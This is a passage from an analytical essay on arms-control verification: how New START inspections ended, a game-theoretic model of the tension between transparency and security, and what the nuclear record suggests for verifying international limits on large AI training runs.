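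In 2022 the United States tried to restart the inspections. Russia refused in August, complaining that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. It postponed a meeting of the commission that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). On 31 January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, although it thought Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

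Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. From that day it sent no more data or notifications, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, which Russia rejected. The United States then withheld its own half-yearly data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June, and refused to admit Russian inspectors.

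These countermeasures were meant to press Russia to return, but it did not. Moscow probably lost less information from them than Washington lost from Russia's suspension, because much about American forces is public. The United States later published its totals of 662 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,419 warheads, according to Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*. Russia published nothing similar.

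On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections or data exchanges. President Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, and in January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). They had not reached an agreement when the treaty lapsed on 5 February. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

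### What satellites can still show

Each side can still count the other's launchers fairly well by satellite, but not the warheads on its missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how the treaty had filled this gap. Twice a year, Russia declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and at each base. Inspectors checked those figures, and Russia notified the United States when missiles went into or out of storage.

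Suppose Russia has 1,540 deployed warheads. In the same month, one submarine enters a shipyard for a long overhaul and another returns to service, each with 16 missiles. Satellites can see both submarines. But if analysts know only that each missile carries three to five warheads, each submarine could account for 48 to 80 warheads, and the new total could be anywhere from 1,508 to 1,572, below or above New START's limit of 1,550. With the treaty's declarations and notifications, the Americans would have had a figure for each submarine.

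Something like this seems to explain the State Department's finding for 2024. Its officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought it had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. They called this a serious compliance concern but did not think that Russia's violations threatened American security. They also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty about the number.

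According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), this assessment rested on NTM, not on-site verification. It counts in favour of NTM that they could rule out large-scale cheating two years after Russia stopped sending data. But the analysts were still relying on declarations and inspections that were only a few years old, and this information goes out of date. The State Department had predicted this problem in an earlier report, writing that its confidence "will diminish over time" (quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*).

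Warhead numbers matter more now because the United States and Russia could each add many warheads from storage without building a missile. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 (800 to 900 in theory) | 200 to 300, perhaps more later |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

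Bombers would be the quickest to load with more weapons, because crews could do it within days or weeks from stores at the same bases. Submarines would take many months, since each has to come into port in turn. Satellites might detect unusual activity around the silos or weapons stores, but a submarine that goes back to sea with eight warheads on each missile looks the same as one with four. American and Russian analysts now both have this problem when they watch each other's submarines.

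Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects intelligence estimates to widen from a narrow figure to a range. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that commanders will then plan for the top of the range and "probably ask for more stuff".

Like the 1972 agreements, New START barred interference with the other side's NTM. If an early-warning satellite fails now, analysts have less reason to assume an innocent cause and might suspect that an attack is under way. The 1974 test treaty still bars interference, but only with the instruments that check its limit on underground tests. The two countries still notify each other of missile launches.

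### Four explanations for the collapse

Russia closed its bases to inspectors in 2022, but the United States chose to let New START's limits lapse in 2026, so the explanations people offer are often about different events.

The war in Ukraine best explains why Russia closed its bases to inspectors. Putin blamed Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and said Russia would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. In his speech of February 2023 he also complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect those bases. The transparency-security trade-off was especially acute here, because a base that inspectors visited might also be a target for a country their government was arming.

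Inspections can still take place during a proxy war. American inspectors began counting Soviet missiles in July 1988, while the United States was still arming the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. But Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington and was already pulling those troops out. In 2023, by contrast, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Moscow would no longer discuss arms control separately from its other disputes with the United States. The pandemic probably made it easier to act on this, because Russia only had to keep inspectors from coming back, not expel them.

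American critics complained that the treaty benefited Russia more. In the first data under the treaty, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521. The United States had to cut both, while Russia was already under those limits and only had to reduce its total of launchers and bombers from 865 to 800. The treaty also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has up to 2,000 and the United States about 200, or the nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that Russia announced in 2018. Except for those two newer weapons, the imbalance was already known in 2010, when the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 and asked for later talks on shorter-range weapons, so it cannot explain why the treaty collapsed when it did.

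China's arsenal had changed much more, growing from roughly 200 warheads to more than 600 by 2024, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. On the day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). China answered that Russia and the United States should cut their much larger arsenals first. Concern about China was the main American reason for not keeping the limits, but it had nothing to do with Russia's refusal to admit inspectors.

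Distrust over alleged violations made both governments less willing to compromise. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, gave the American account in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said that Russian violations had led Trump to abandon the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. He also accused Russia of ignoring the promises Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin made in 1991 and 1992 to cut shorter-range nuclear weapons. Those promises did not provide for inspections, so the two sides could never settle who had kept them. By 2026 Russia had also left the CFE Treaty, and few people in either government had recent experience of treaties that worked.

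### Whether the expiry served American interests

DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the expiry was "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint". He argued that a treaty with Russia alone could not suit a world with a third large nuclear power. New START's limits had covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear weapons, but only a fraction of Russia's and none of China's. The United States could now put stored warheads back on its missiles if the president decided it needed them to deter both rivals at once. DiNanno conceded that the inspections and data exchanges had been useful.

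According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), opponents of accepting Putin's offer argued that preparing to add warheads might take several years, that one renewal would create pressure for more, and that without verification nobody could tell whether the offer was sincere.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told senators that Russia could race ahead in loading extra warheads if the United States ignored the offer of a one-year extension and began to expand its own force. She thought the extension would not have delayed any vital part of the American response to China. Jane Vaynman, a scholar and former State Department adviser, doubted that adding warheads would help for long, because Russia and China would probably add their own, and the United States would have paid for a larger force without solving the problem.

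Gottemoeller's argument about time is the stronger of her two. If adding warheads takes several years to prepare, as her opponents say, then a one-year limit on deployed weapons would have constrained the United States very little, provided that it allowed those preparations. Her warning about a Russian sprint is less certain, because the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has at least as many warheads to add as Russia. The opponents were right that Putin's offer lacked verification, but inspections had already stopped by 2026. The choice was between a limit that satellites could roughly check and no limit, and the limit still seems better for a government that was not yet ready to exceed it.

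DiNanno's case is stronger over the long term. A treaty that held American forces at their 2010 level through the 2030s, while China's arsenal approached the same size, would have been hard to defend. That is a reason to negotiate different limits, but Washington had none to offer in February. Nikolai Sokov and Pavel Podvig, two Russian experts who now work abroad, wrote in Russia Matters that the outcome was a loss for both countries.

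### Site visits and the Shenzhen statement

Six months later there were still no talks. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

China showed slightly more interest. American and Chinese officials had talked informally during the year about visiting each other's nuclear sites, according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried in October 2026. One source said the Chinese had raised the idea. The two sides discussed visits to the US Department of Energy's laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the Americans were open to including nuclear test sites. They talked mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

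Visits to laboratories would not show how many missiles China has in its new silo fields, which is Washington's main worry. Visits to test sites could bear on DiNanno's accusation, made in his Geneva speech, that China carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hid it in a cavity, a method that worried American scientists in the late 1950s. Around the end of September 2026, American scientists set off 16 tons of conventional explosive underground in Nevada to try out ways of detecting such tests. In 1988 the Soviet and American governments eased a similar dispute with joint measurements, but by then they had been exchanging data and arguing over limits for years. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces. Some former American officials suspected that it had suggested the visits to create a good mood before a summit.

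On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first talks between all three countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the joint statement contained no steps towards limits. It also included no monitoring and did not mention the site visits.

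Xi's own remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may mean little, since he had pointed to the two countries' larger arsenals when he met Trump in September. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

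## Which political conditions made each step acceptable

Inspection grew more intrusive, but not steadily. The table compares eleven sets of rules on the six questions about intrusiveness. The dates show when governments settled the terms.

| Rules | What outsiders observe | Has the host declared the place? | Who starts the visit | Notice | Can the host refuse? | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
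| SALT, 1972 | Silos, submarines and test flights, from a distance | No list of sites | Either side, at any time | None | It may not conceal or interfere | Satellites, radars, receivers |
| Stockholm, 1986 | Troops in the field, not inside bases | No, any area | Any state with doubts | 36 hours | No, but it can close sensitive areas | Maps, cameras |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles at listed sites, cargo leaving one factory | Yes | The other side, within a quota | 16 hours, with the site named after landing | No | Tape measures, scales, radiation detectors, an X-ray scanner |
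| Test ban protocol, 1990 | The shock wave and the rock around it | Yes | The other side, once the host announces a test | The host announces a test 200 days ahead | Not if the planned yield is above 35 kilotons | Cables, seismographs, rock samples |
| CFE, 1990 | Tanks and other weapons at military units | Yes, and other areas on request | The other side, within a quota | Short | Only outside declared sites | No special equipment |
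| START, 1991 | Covered warheads, serial numbers | Yes | The other side, within a quota | 16 hours, with the site named after landing | No, but it can suspend visits in a crisis | Mostly tape measures |
| Iraq, 1991 | Buildings, equipment, documents | No, any place | The inspectors | Often none | No | Cameras, aircraft |
| CWC routine, 1992 | Reaction vessels, stocks, records | Yes | The OPCW | 24 to 120 hours | No, but it can cover unrelated secrets | Chemical samples |
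| CWC challenge, 1992 | Any building, with some things covered | No, any place | Any member with a suspicion | 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 before entry | No, but it can limit what the team sees | Chemical samples |
| South Africa, 1993 | Bomb parts, uranium, production records | Any site of the old programme | The IAEA, by invitation | No fixed period | Yes | Uranium measurements, audits |
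| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Buildings, records, traces of nuclear material | Not always | The IAEA, often to settle a question | 24 hours, or 2 during another visit | No, but it can offer other ways to settle the question | Swabs, radiation detectors |

New START (2010) followed START closely, with fewer visits and no factory post.

Only Iraq, which had lost a war, was subject to the most intrusive terms on nearly every point. Other governments that opened undeclared sites kept some limits. Inspectors under the Stockholm agreement could go to any area but could not enter a base, and a host facing a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention gets days to prepare. START inspectors could stand five metres from the front end of a working nuclear missile, but only at a listed base.

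### A model of what each side can accept

Coe and Vaynman explain such bargains with a model of two states. One might arm in secret, and the other can respond with an arms race or a war. Either response wastes resources, so both states could gain from a deal that avoids both.

The deal's monitoring must be good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

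If we ignore the slight discount that the model applies to future gains, the transparency requirement is:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, which is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. G is how much better off a successful cheater would be than one that was caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

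Suppose two states have 200 points to divide. A conflict would destroy 20 points, leaving the inspecting state with 130 and the second state with 50. If the second state armed successfully, it would get 150. Each attempt uses up 2 points and has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8 points. If satellites detect 20 per cent of attempts, the expected loss is 0.28 × 20, or 5.6 points, and cheating is still worthwhile. Satellites would have to detect at least a third of attempts to prevent it.

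Inspectors can raise the detection rate, but what they learn may also help their own side in a conflict. The inspected state can expel them and then arm, which on these figures is worth 58 points to it. The deal must give the inspected state at least that much, which leaves at most 142 points for the inspecting state. If the inspecting state could get more than 142 by attacking while its inspectors have access, the deal fails the security requirement.

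| Monitoring | Attempts detected | Points after a conflict (inspecting state, inspected state) | Expected loss from cheating | Expected gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 130, 50 | 5.6 | 8.0 | Cheating pays |
| Visits to listed sites | 50% | 135, 47 | 9.9 | 8.3 | A deal is possible |
| Visits anywhere | 90% | 150, 35 | 13.7 | 9.5 | Too revealing |

If the listed sites also held the country's most sensitive secrets, visits to them might be worth 145 points to the inspecting state instead of 135. No kind of monitoring in the table would then meet both requirements.

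In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This generously assumes that monitors never mistake compliance for cheating, and that each government acts as a single person and responds as soon as it has evidence. The long American arguments over Soviet yields and telemetry fit neither assumption.

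The model also predicts that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, since a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. The INF Treaty is compatible with this prediction, even though its ban made the SS-20 easier to monitor. The Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads, so it would have gained little by hiding a few SS-20s.

### Testing the model on three arms races

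Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but their share of spending does not show that the trade-off caused all of it.

In Iraq, they argue, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington were possible but would have endangered Saddam Hussein. As evidence that such inspections could have worked, they cite the American search after the 2003 invasion, which settled at modest cost, despite an insurgency, whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the searchers worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen.

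The interwar evidence is more persuasive. The 1922 Washington and 1930 London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because they would have exposed how low its own stocks had fallen, the "bareness of the cupboard" in one minister's words. That might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly it defended the Philippines.

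Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have verified limits on armies and aircraft, because British and French officials thought the Allied inspections in Germany had worked. *The Theory and the Technology of Verification* counts those inspections as a failure. If the paper is right, even intrusive inspection might not have met the transparency requirement, and Britain's secrets were only part of the problem.

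Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. They attribute the failure of the 1964 missile freeze and the success of SALT in 1972 to better satellites. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so this can be only part of the explanation. The switch to limiting launchers and the growth of the Soviet arsenal also helped SALT succeed.

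The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, while it was resisting them in the test ban talks. This is good evidence that Moscow objected more to what inspectors might see on its own territory than to inspection itself.

### Technologies with many uses

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have extended this reasoning to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Monitors have to get closer if the two versions look alike, and each visit also reveals more about other weapons and products if the technology is widely used.

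Nuclear plants are hard to classify from outside because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the plants do little else, and they usually stand apart from other industry and ordinary military bases, so a government can admit IAEA inspectors without showing them how its army works. Warships, by contrast, are mixed in with the rest of a country's shipping and naval secrets, but they are easy to recognise, so spies and newspapers could monitor them.

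Technologies are hardest to limit when their military and civilian uses are both widespread and hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and by the late 1970s both armies and businesses used satellites. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. Verification was a large part of the problem, though worsening relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also hurt the talks.

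Chemical weapons fall in between, because few military units handled them but industry widely uses the chemicals involved. This helps explain why the CWC protects company secrets so carefully.

### New leaders and sudden shocks

Neither theory explains why a government accepts in one year what it refused the year before. Six conditions might: a change of leadership or relations, a shock, an earlier and weaker agreement, techniques for hiding unrelated secrets, equal exposure, and support from industry. The evidence for all six is thin. Governments settled nine of the eleven sets of rules between 1986 and 1993, often with the same officials, so the cases are not independent. Outsiders also gained access in every case, so a condition the cases share may have been just as common where talks failed. For example, the 1963 test ban talks produced no inspections, even though they followed a shock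 (the Cuban missile crisis) and an American offer of safeguards against spying.

A change of leadership best explains why the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to on-site inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev objected that inspectors would find Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspectors would have found the same weaknesses under earlier leaders, but Gorbachev's government no longer treated the army's embarrassment as a threat to the country. Some historians think Gorbachev also welcomed inspections as a way to supervise his own military.

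Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues more broadly that domestic political upheaval can open the way to arms control by making rivals uncertain about each other. One route, according to CSIS's announcement of a talk on the book (2026), is a lightly monitored agreement that serves as a hedge. This is plausible because a government that cannot tell who will lead its rival in five years has a reason to secure limits now. South Africa's openness to the IAEA during its transition from white rule also shows that upheaval can make access easier, although the IAEA was not a rival.

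Upheaval can also make a government less willing to accept inspection. Saddam kept inspectors out of his palaces mainly because he feared a coup. Governments can also come to accept inspection without a change of leader. Germany resisted the Additional Protocol and then accepted it under the same chancellor, Helmut Kohl.

Relations between the two states are an even less reliable guide than leadership. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that states have signed agreements when relations were good and when they were bad, and cite the INF Treaty as one negotiated amid tension. Relations were tense when the talks began in the early 1980s, but they were improving by the time the two sides settled the inspection rules in 1987.

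Shocks have a mixed record of producing more intrusive verification too. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders negotiate seriously only when they feel the cost of having no agreement, and that the Cuban missile crisis made them feel it. He doubts that the lesser scare of 1983, when the Soviets reportedly mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, had the same effect. The missile crisis led to a treaty without inspectors, whereas the discovery of Iraq's enrichment programme led to wider access for inspectors. Fear of war gave governments a reason to reach some agreement. The discovery in Iraq also showed them which inspection rule had failed, because the secret work had been going on beside buildings that inspectors regularly visited.

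### Earlier agreements and ways to hide secrets

An earlier, weaker agreement made the next one easier to write. START's negotiators reused the INF notice periods, and the Additional Protocol was built on safeguards that most states had already accepted. Officials also knew from experience what an inspection would cost and how inspectors behaved. The INF Treaty, however, had almost nothing to build on. The first Stockholm inspection took place in August 1987, about three months before the two sides finished the INF text, and did not involve missile bases. Earlier agreements therefore seem to have made later ones quicker to negotiate and more detailed, but not to have been necessary for a breakthrough.

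The most consistent condition was that states could hide unrelated secrets. All the inspection rules they negotiated between 1986 and 1997 allowed this in some way, from the restricted areas at Stockholm to START's warhead covers and the CWC's managed access.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains why it is difficult for a host state to protect its secrets during inspections. The host needs "demonstrable control", meaning proof that an instrument collects only what the treaty allows. To provide it, the inspecting state may have to reveal how the instrument works, which it may want to keep secret. The duplicate equipment in the test ban protocols avoided much of this difficulty, but the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk did not.

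Covering sensitive items with cloth or screens doesn't help when the site itself is secret. A visitor to Saddam's palaces could still learn how his guards worked.

### Equal exposure and support from industry

When both sides had to accept the same inspections, each had a reason to moderate its demands, as the United States did in the INF talks. American agencies had already argued about this over chemical weapons in 1984, according to Coe and Vaynman. The Defense Secretary's office wanted unimpeded access to military and government sites, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies opposed proposing anything that the United States could not itself accept.

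Equal terms can therefore make an agreement possible by weakening it, or they can prevent one. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, even though it had discovered a huge Soviet programme. According to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite, it did so mainly to protect American biological defence work.

The Additional Protocol shows that states will sometimes accept unequal terms. Most states without nuclear weapons adopted it even though the nuclear powers accepted only parts of it. But this inequality is one reason Egypt and Brazil still refuse to adopt it.

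Industry's support mattered most for the CWC, whose inspectors had to enter private plants in dozens of countries. The INF Treaty did not need such support, partly because it affected only a few American contractors. When inspectors need to enter thousands of private sites, companies have many more opportunities to obstruct them and more influence over the ratification vote.

### Keeping access

Most of the conditions that helped New START in 2010 were still in place when Russia closed its bases in 2022. The two countries had equal quotas, procedures for covering warheads and decades of experience with inspections. But letting Americans in had become more dangerous for Russia, because the United States was arming a country that was attacking Russian bases. In the numerical example, the value of visits to listed sites had risen from 135 to 145 points for the inspecting state. The deal would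 have failed the security requirement even though the inspectors would have seen nothing new.

This helps explain why governments can lose inspection access without changing their minds about limits. In its last three years, New START worked more like SALT, with limits that only satellites and other national technical means could check.

Interruptions also matter because once visits have stopped, a government can keep inspectors out by doing nothing. Visits stopped in 2001 and 2009 because of treaty timetables, and in 2020 because of the pandemic.

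Cheating has been less decisive than many governments claim. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty in the 1980s by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that some Americans wanted to leave the treaty over it. The United States stayed in and negotiated the INF Treaty and START with the Soviet Union, and the two sides settled the radar dispute in 1989. But in 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty over the 9M729 missile. In the 1980s both governments wanted further agreements, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to give up the radar and the United States a reason to wait. The quality of the evidence probably doesn't explain the different outcomes.

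Egel and Vaynman also argue that a violated agreement may be worth keeping for the information it provides. In 2014, the Open Skies Treaty gave the United States evidence of Russian activity in Ukraine that US officials could share without revealing intelligence sources. This argument is strongest when the other state still admits inspectors or aircraft, and by 2023 Russia no longer admitted inspectors under New START.

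International inspectors have kept their access better than American and Russian inspectors have. The IAEA and the OPCW still inspect in most of the world, partly because a quarrel between two members does not stop visits to the others. Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state has complied, so that the state's rival learns nothing else. They cite Iraq as an example of how this can fail. Iran's secrecy about its uranium after the 2025 bombing suggests that a state at risk of attack may not trust any monitor.

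## What the history predicts for verifying AI agreements

No treaty yet gives one government the right to check how another develops artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an emergency channel, but neither measure includes verification. The arms control record can still suggest what a verifiable agreement would need and when governments might accept one.

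### Declaring large training runs

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does well on a huge body of examples. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance every run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Outsiders would monitor the declared runs. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was doing without limiting how much either could train.

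In Daley's scheme, national laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large groups of chips to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips. If they didn't match, the body could ask for managed access, a form of inspection that lets the host hide unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were significant and what the consequences would be.

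If the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, a company with 20,000 chips would reach it in 58 days. The chips and their cooling might draw 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes.

### What satellites, power data and sales records could show

A data centre of that size is hard to hide. Satellites could photograph its construction, cooling equipment and power lines, much as they photographed silos in the 1960s. Electricity data would show when the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. If the company uses all 20,000 chips for 80 days on one run, it passes the threshold and has to declare the run, but two unrelated runs of 40 days each would both fall below the threshold. Power use would be roughly the same in both cases, and might also be the same if the chips were answering customers' questions.

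Chip sales records would show how many chips a country could have, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but they are less useful for showing who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent chips in a third country over the internet, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. American records may also cover less of China's supply in future. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that month that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Export controls can therefore make verification harder, since American sales records don't include chips that China makes for itself.

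Daley thinks monitors checking whether one run had passed the threshold might need to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training job looks like. All of this requires the owner's cooperation.

Negotiators could avoid some intrusive inspections by copying SALT II, which counted every launcher of a type that had fired multiple-warhead missiles as if it held one. An AI agreement could treat any site with enough linked chips to reach the computing threshold in 90 days, about 13,000 in this example, as if it were running a training job that large. Monitors would then count chips without inspecting the jobs running on them. But the rule would also cover data centres that only serve customers, and a developer could try to avoid it by spreading one training run over several smaller sites.

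### Baker's case for cautious optimism

Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the main foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to levels that governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. He considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and only one way of checking it, which uses mechanisms built into the chips. Inspectors would visit mainly to confirm that the chips were where they should be and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms.

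Baker acknowledged that governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but he pointed out that nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their missile bases. He also expected that chip owners will fear for their data and software. To address this, his first preparation was for researchers to develop methods of checking chips, which would have to protect privacy, resist sabotage and not cost too much.

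The second preparation was to build a limited verification system early, with legal powers that governments could quickly extend once they had the political will. He noted that every strong nuclear verification system had grown out of a weaker one. IAEA safeguards, for example, covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as the nuclear non-proliferation inspections that states already accept, or less. The estimate included the inspectors' budget and interruptions to data centres, but not the cost of making the chips verifiable, which would need further research to keep down. He also assumed that the rules would apply only to heavy computation in data centres and that nobody could get round them with ordinary consumer chips.

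A simple calculation supports the idea that inspections could be cheap. Suppose a country lists 100,000 chips and secretly moves 13,000 of them elsewhere for an undeclared 90-day run. Inspectors who asked to see 20 of the listed chips, chosen at random, would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But they would find nothing wrong if the 13,000 chips had never been on the list. Baker's system would therefore need some equivalent of the IAEA's search for undeclared material, using intelligence, satellite images and purchase records.

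His optimism has a weakness in that he counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear system faced one at least as hard and succeeded, but his examples come from different systems. States accepted the IAEA's costs in an industry that held few military secrets, while the two countries that opened their missile bases allowed only a handful of visits a year. An AI agreement might need frequent checks at places full of commercial and military secrets, and no nuclear system shows that governments would accept that combination.

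Baker also found no known major detection failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, among which he included New START's. The finding is fair, but it rests on few known attempts at serious cheating. It also doesn't show whether inspectors will keep their access, which they lost under New START.

### Daley's objection that better monitoring reveals more

Writing three years later, Daley is less hopeful about the technology Baker relied on. He accepts that chips might use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without disclosing the details. But he doubts this would be enough to protect secrets, because the other side can combine even a narrow report with everything else it knows.

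If a laboratory's chips reported once a week whether any run had passed a tenth of the threshold, each report would reveal almost nothing, but a year of them, combined with the laboratory's electricity use, hiring and product launches, could show how often it starts a large run and how long it takes to turn one into a product. Gaps in the reports might show how reliable a country's data centres are. The other side could also store the reports and study them later with better AI, so the laboratory would have to worry about methods that don't exist yet.

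Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears leaks restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of leaks. The 1960s test ban talks followed part of this pattern, with critics citing hypothetical tests in giant cavities.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on without having to trust them. The anti-intrusiveness device in the 1990 test protocol did something similar. It could separate the weapon's signals from the shock wave because they arrived at different times. In a training run, however, the evidence of compliance and the laboratory's secrets come from the same chips at the same moment. Daley cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but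 he calls it conjecture that filtering would hold up against a determined state.

His other objection applies even if filtering works. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival. In the model from the last section, a successful cheater went from 50 points to 150, and cheating was a bad bet only if monitors detected at least a third of attempts. If a successful cheater won all 200 points, monitors would have to detect 61 per cent.

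President Trump talks as if he believes something like this. On 20 November 2026 he said that "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI), according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. He also said that the United States was ahead and China second. At the same press conference he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, so either he doesn't quite mean the first remark or he has in mind safeguards that would not reduce the American lead.

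Some sceptics reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argued in July that governments make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons that they can count and cap (NIPP, 2026). In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and the contest is over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to counting AI models but a weaker one to counting chips, because IAEA safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention both track the inputs of civilian industries. But nobody has ever verified a limit on talent.

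### Research that both sides trust

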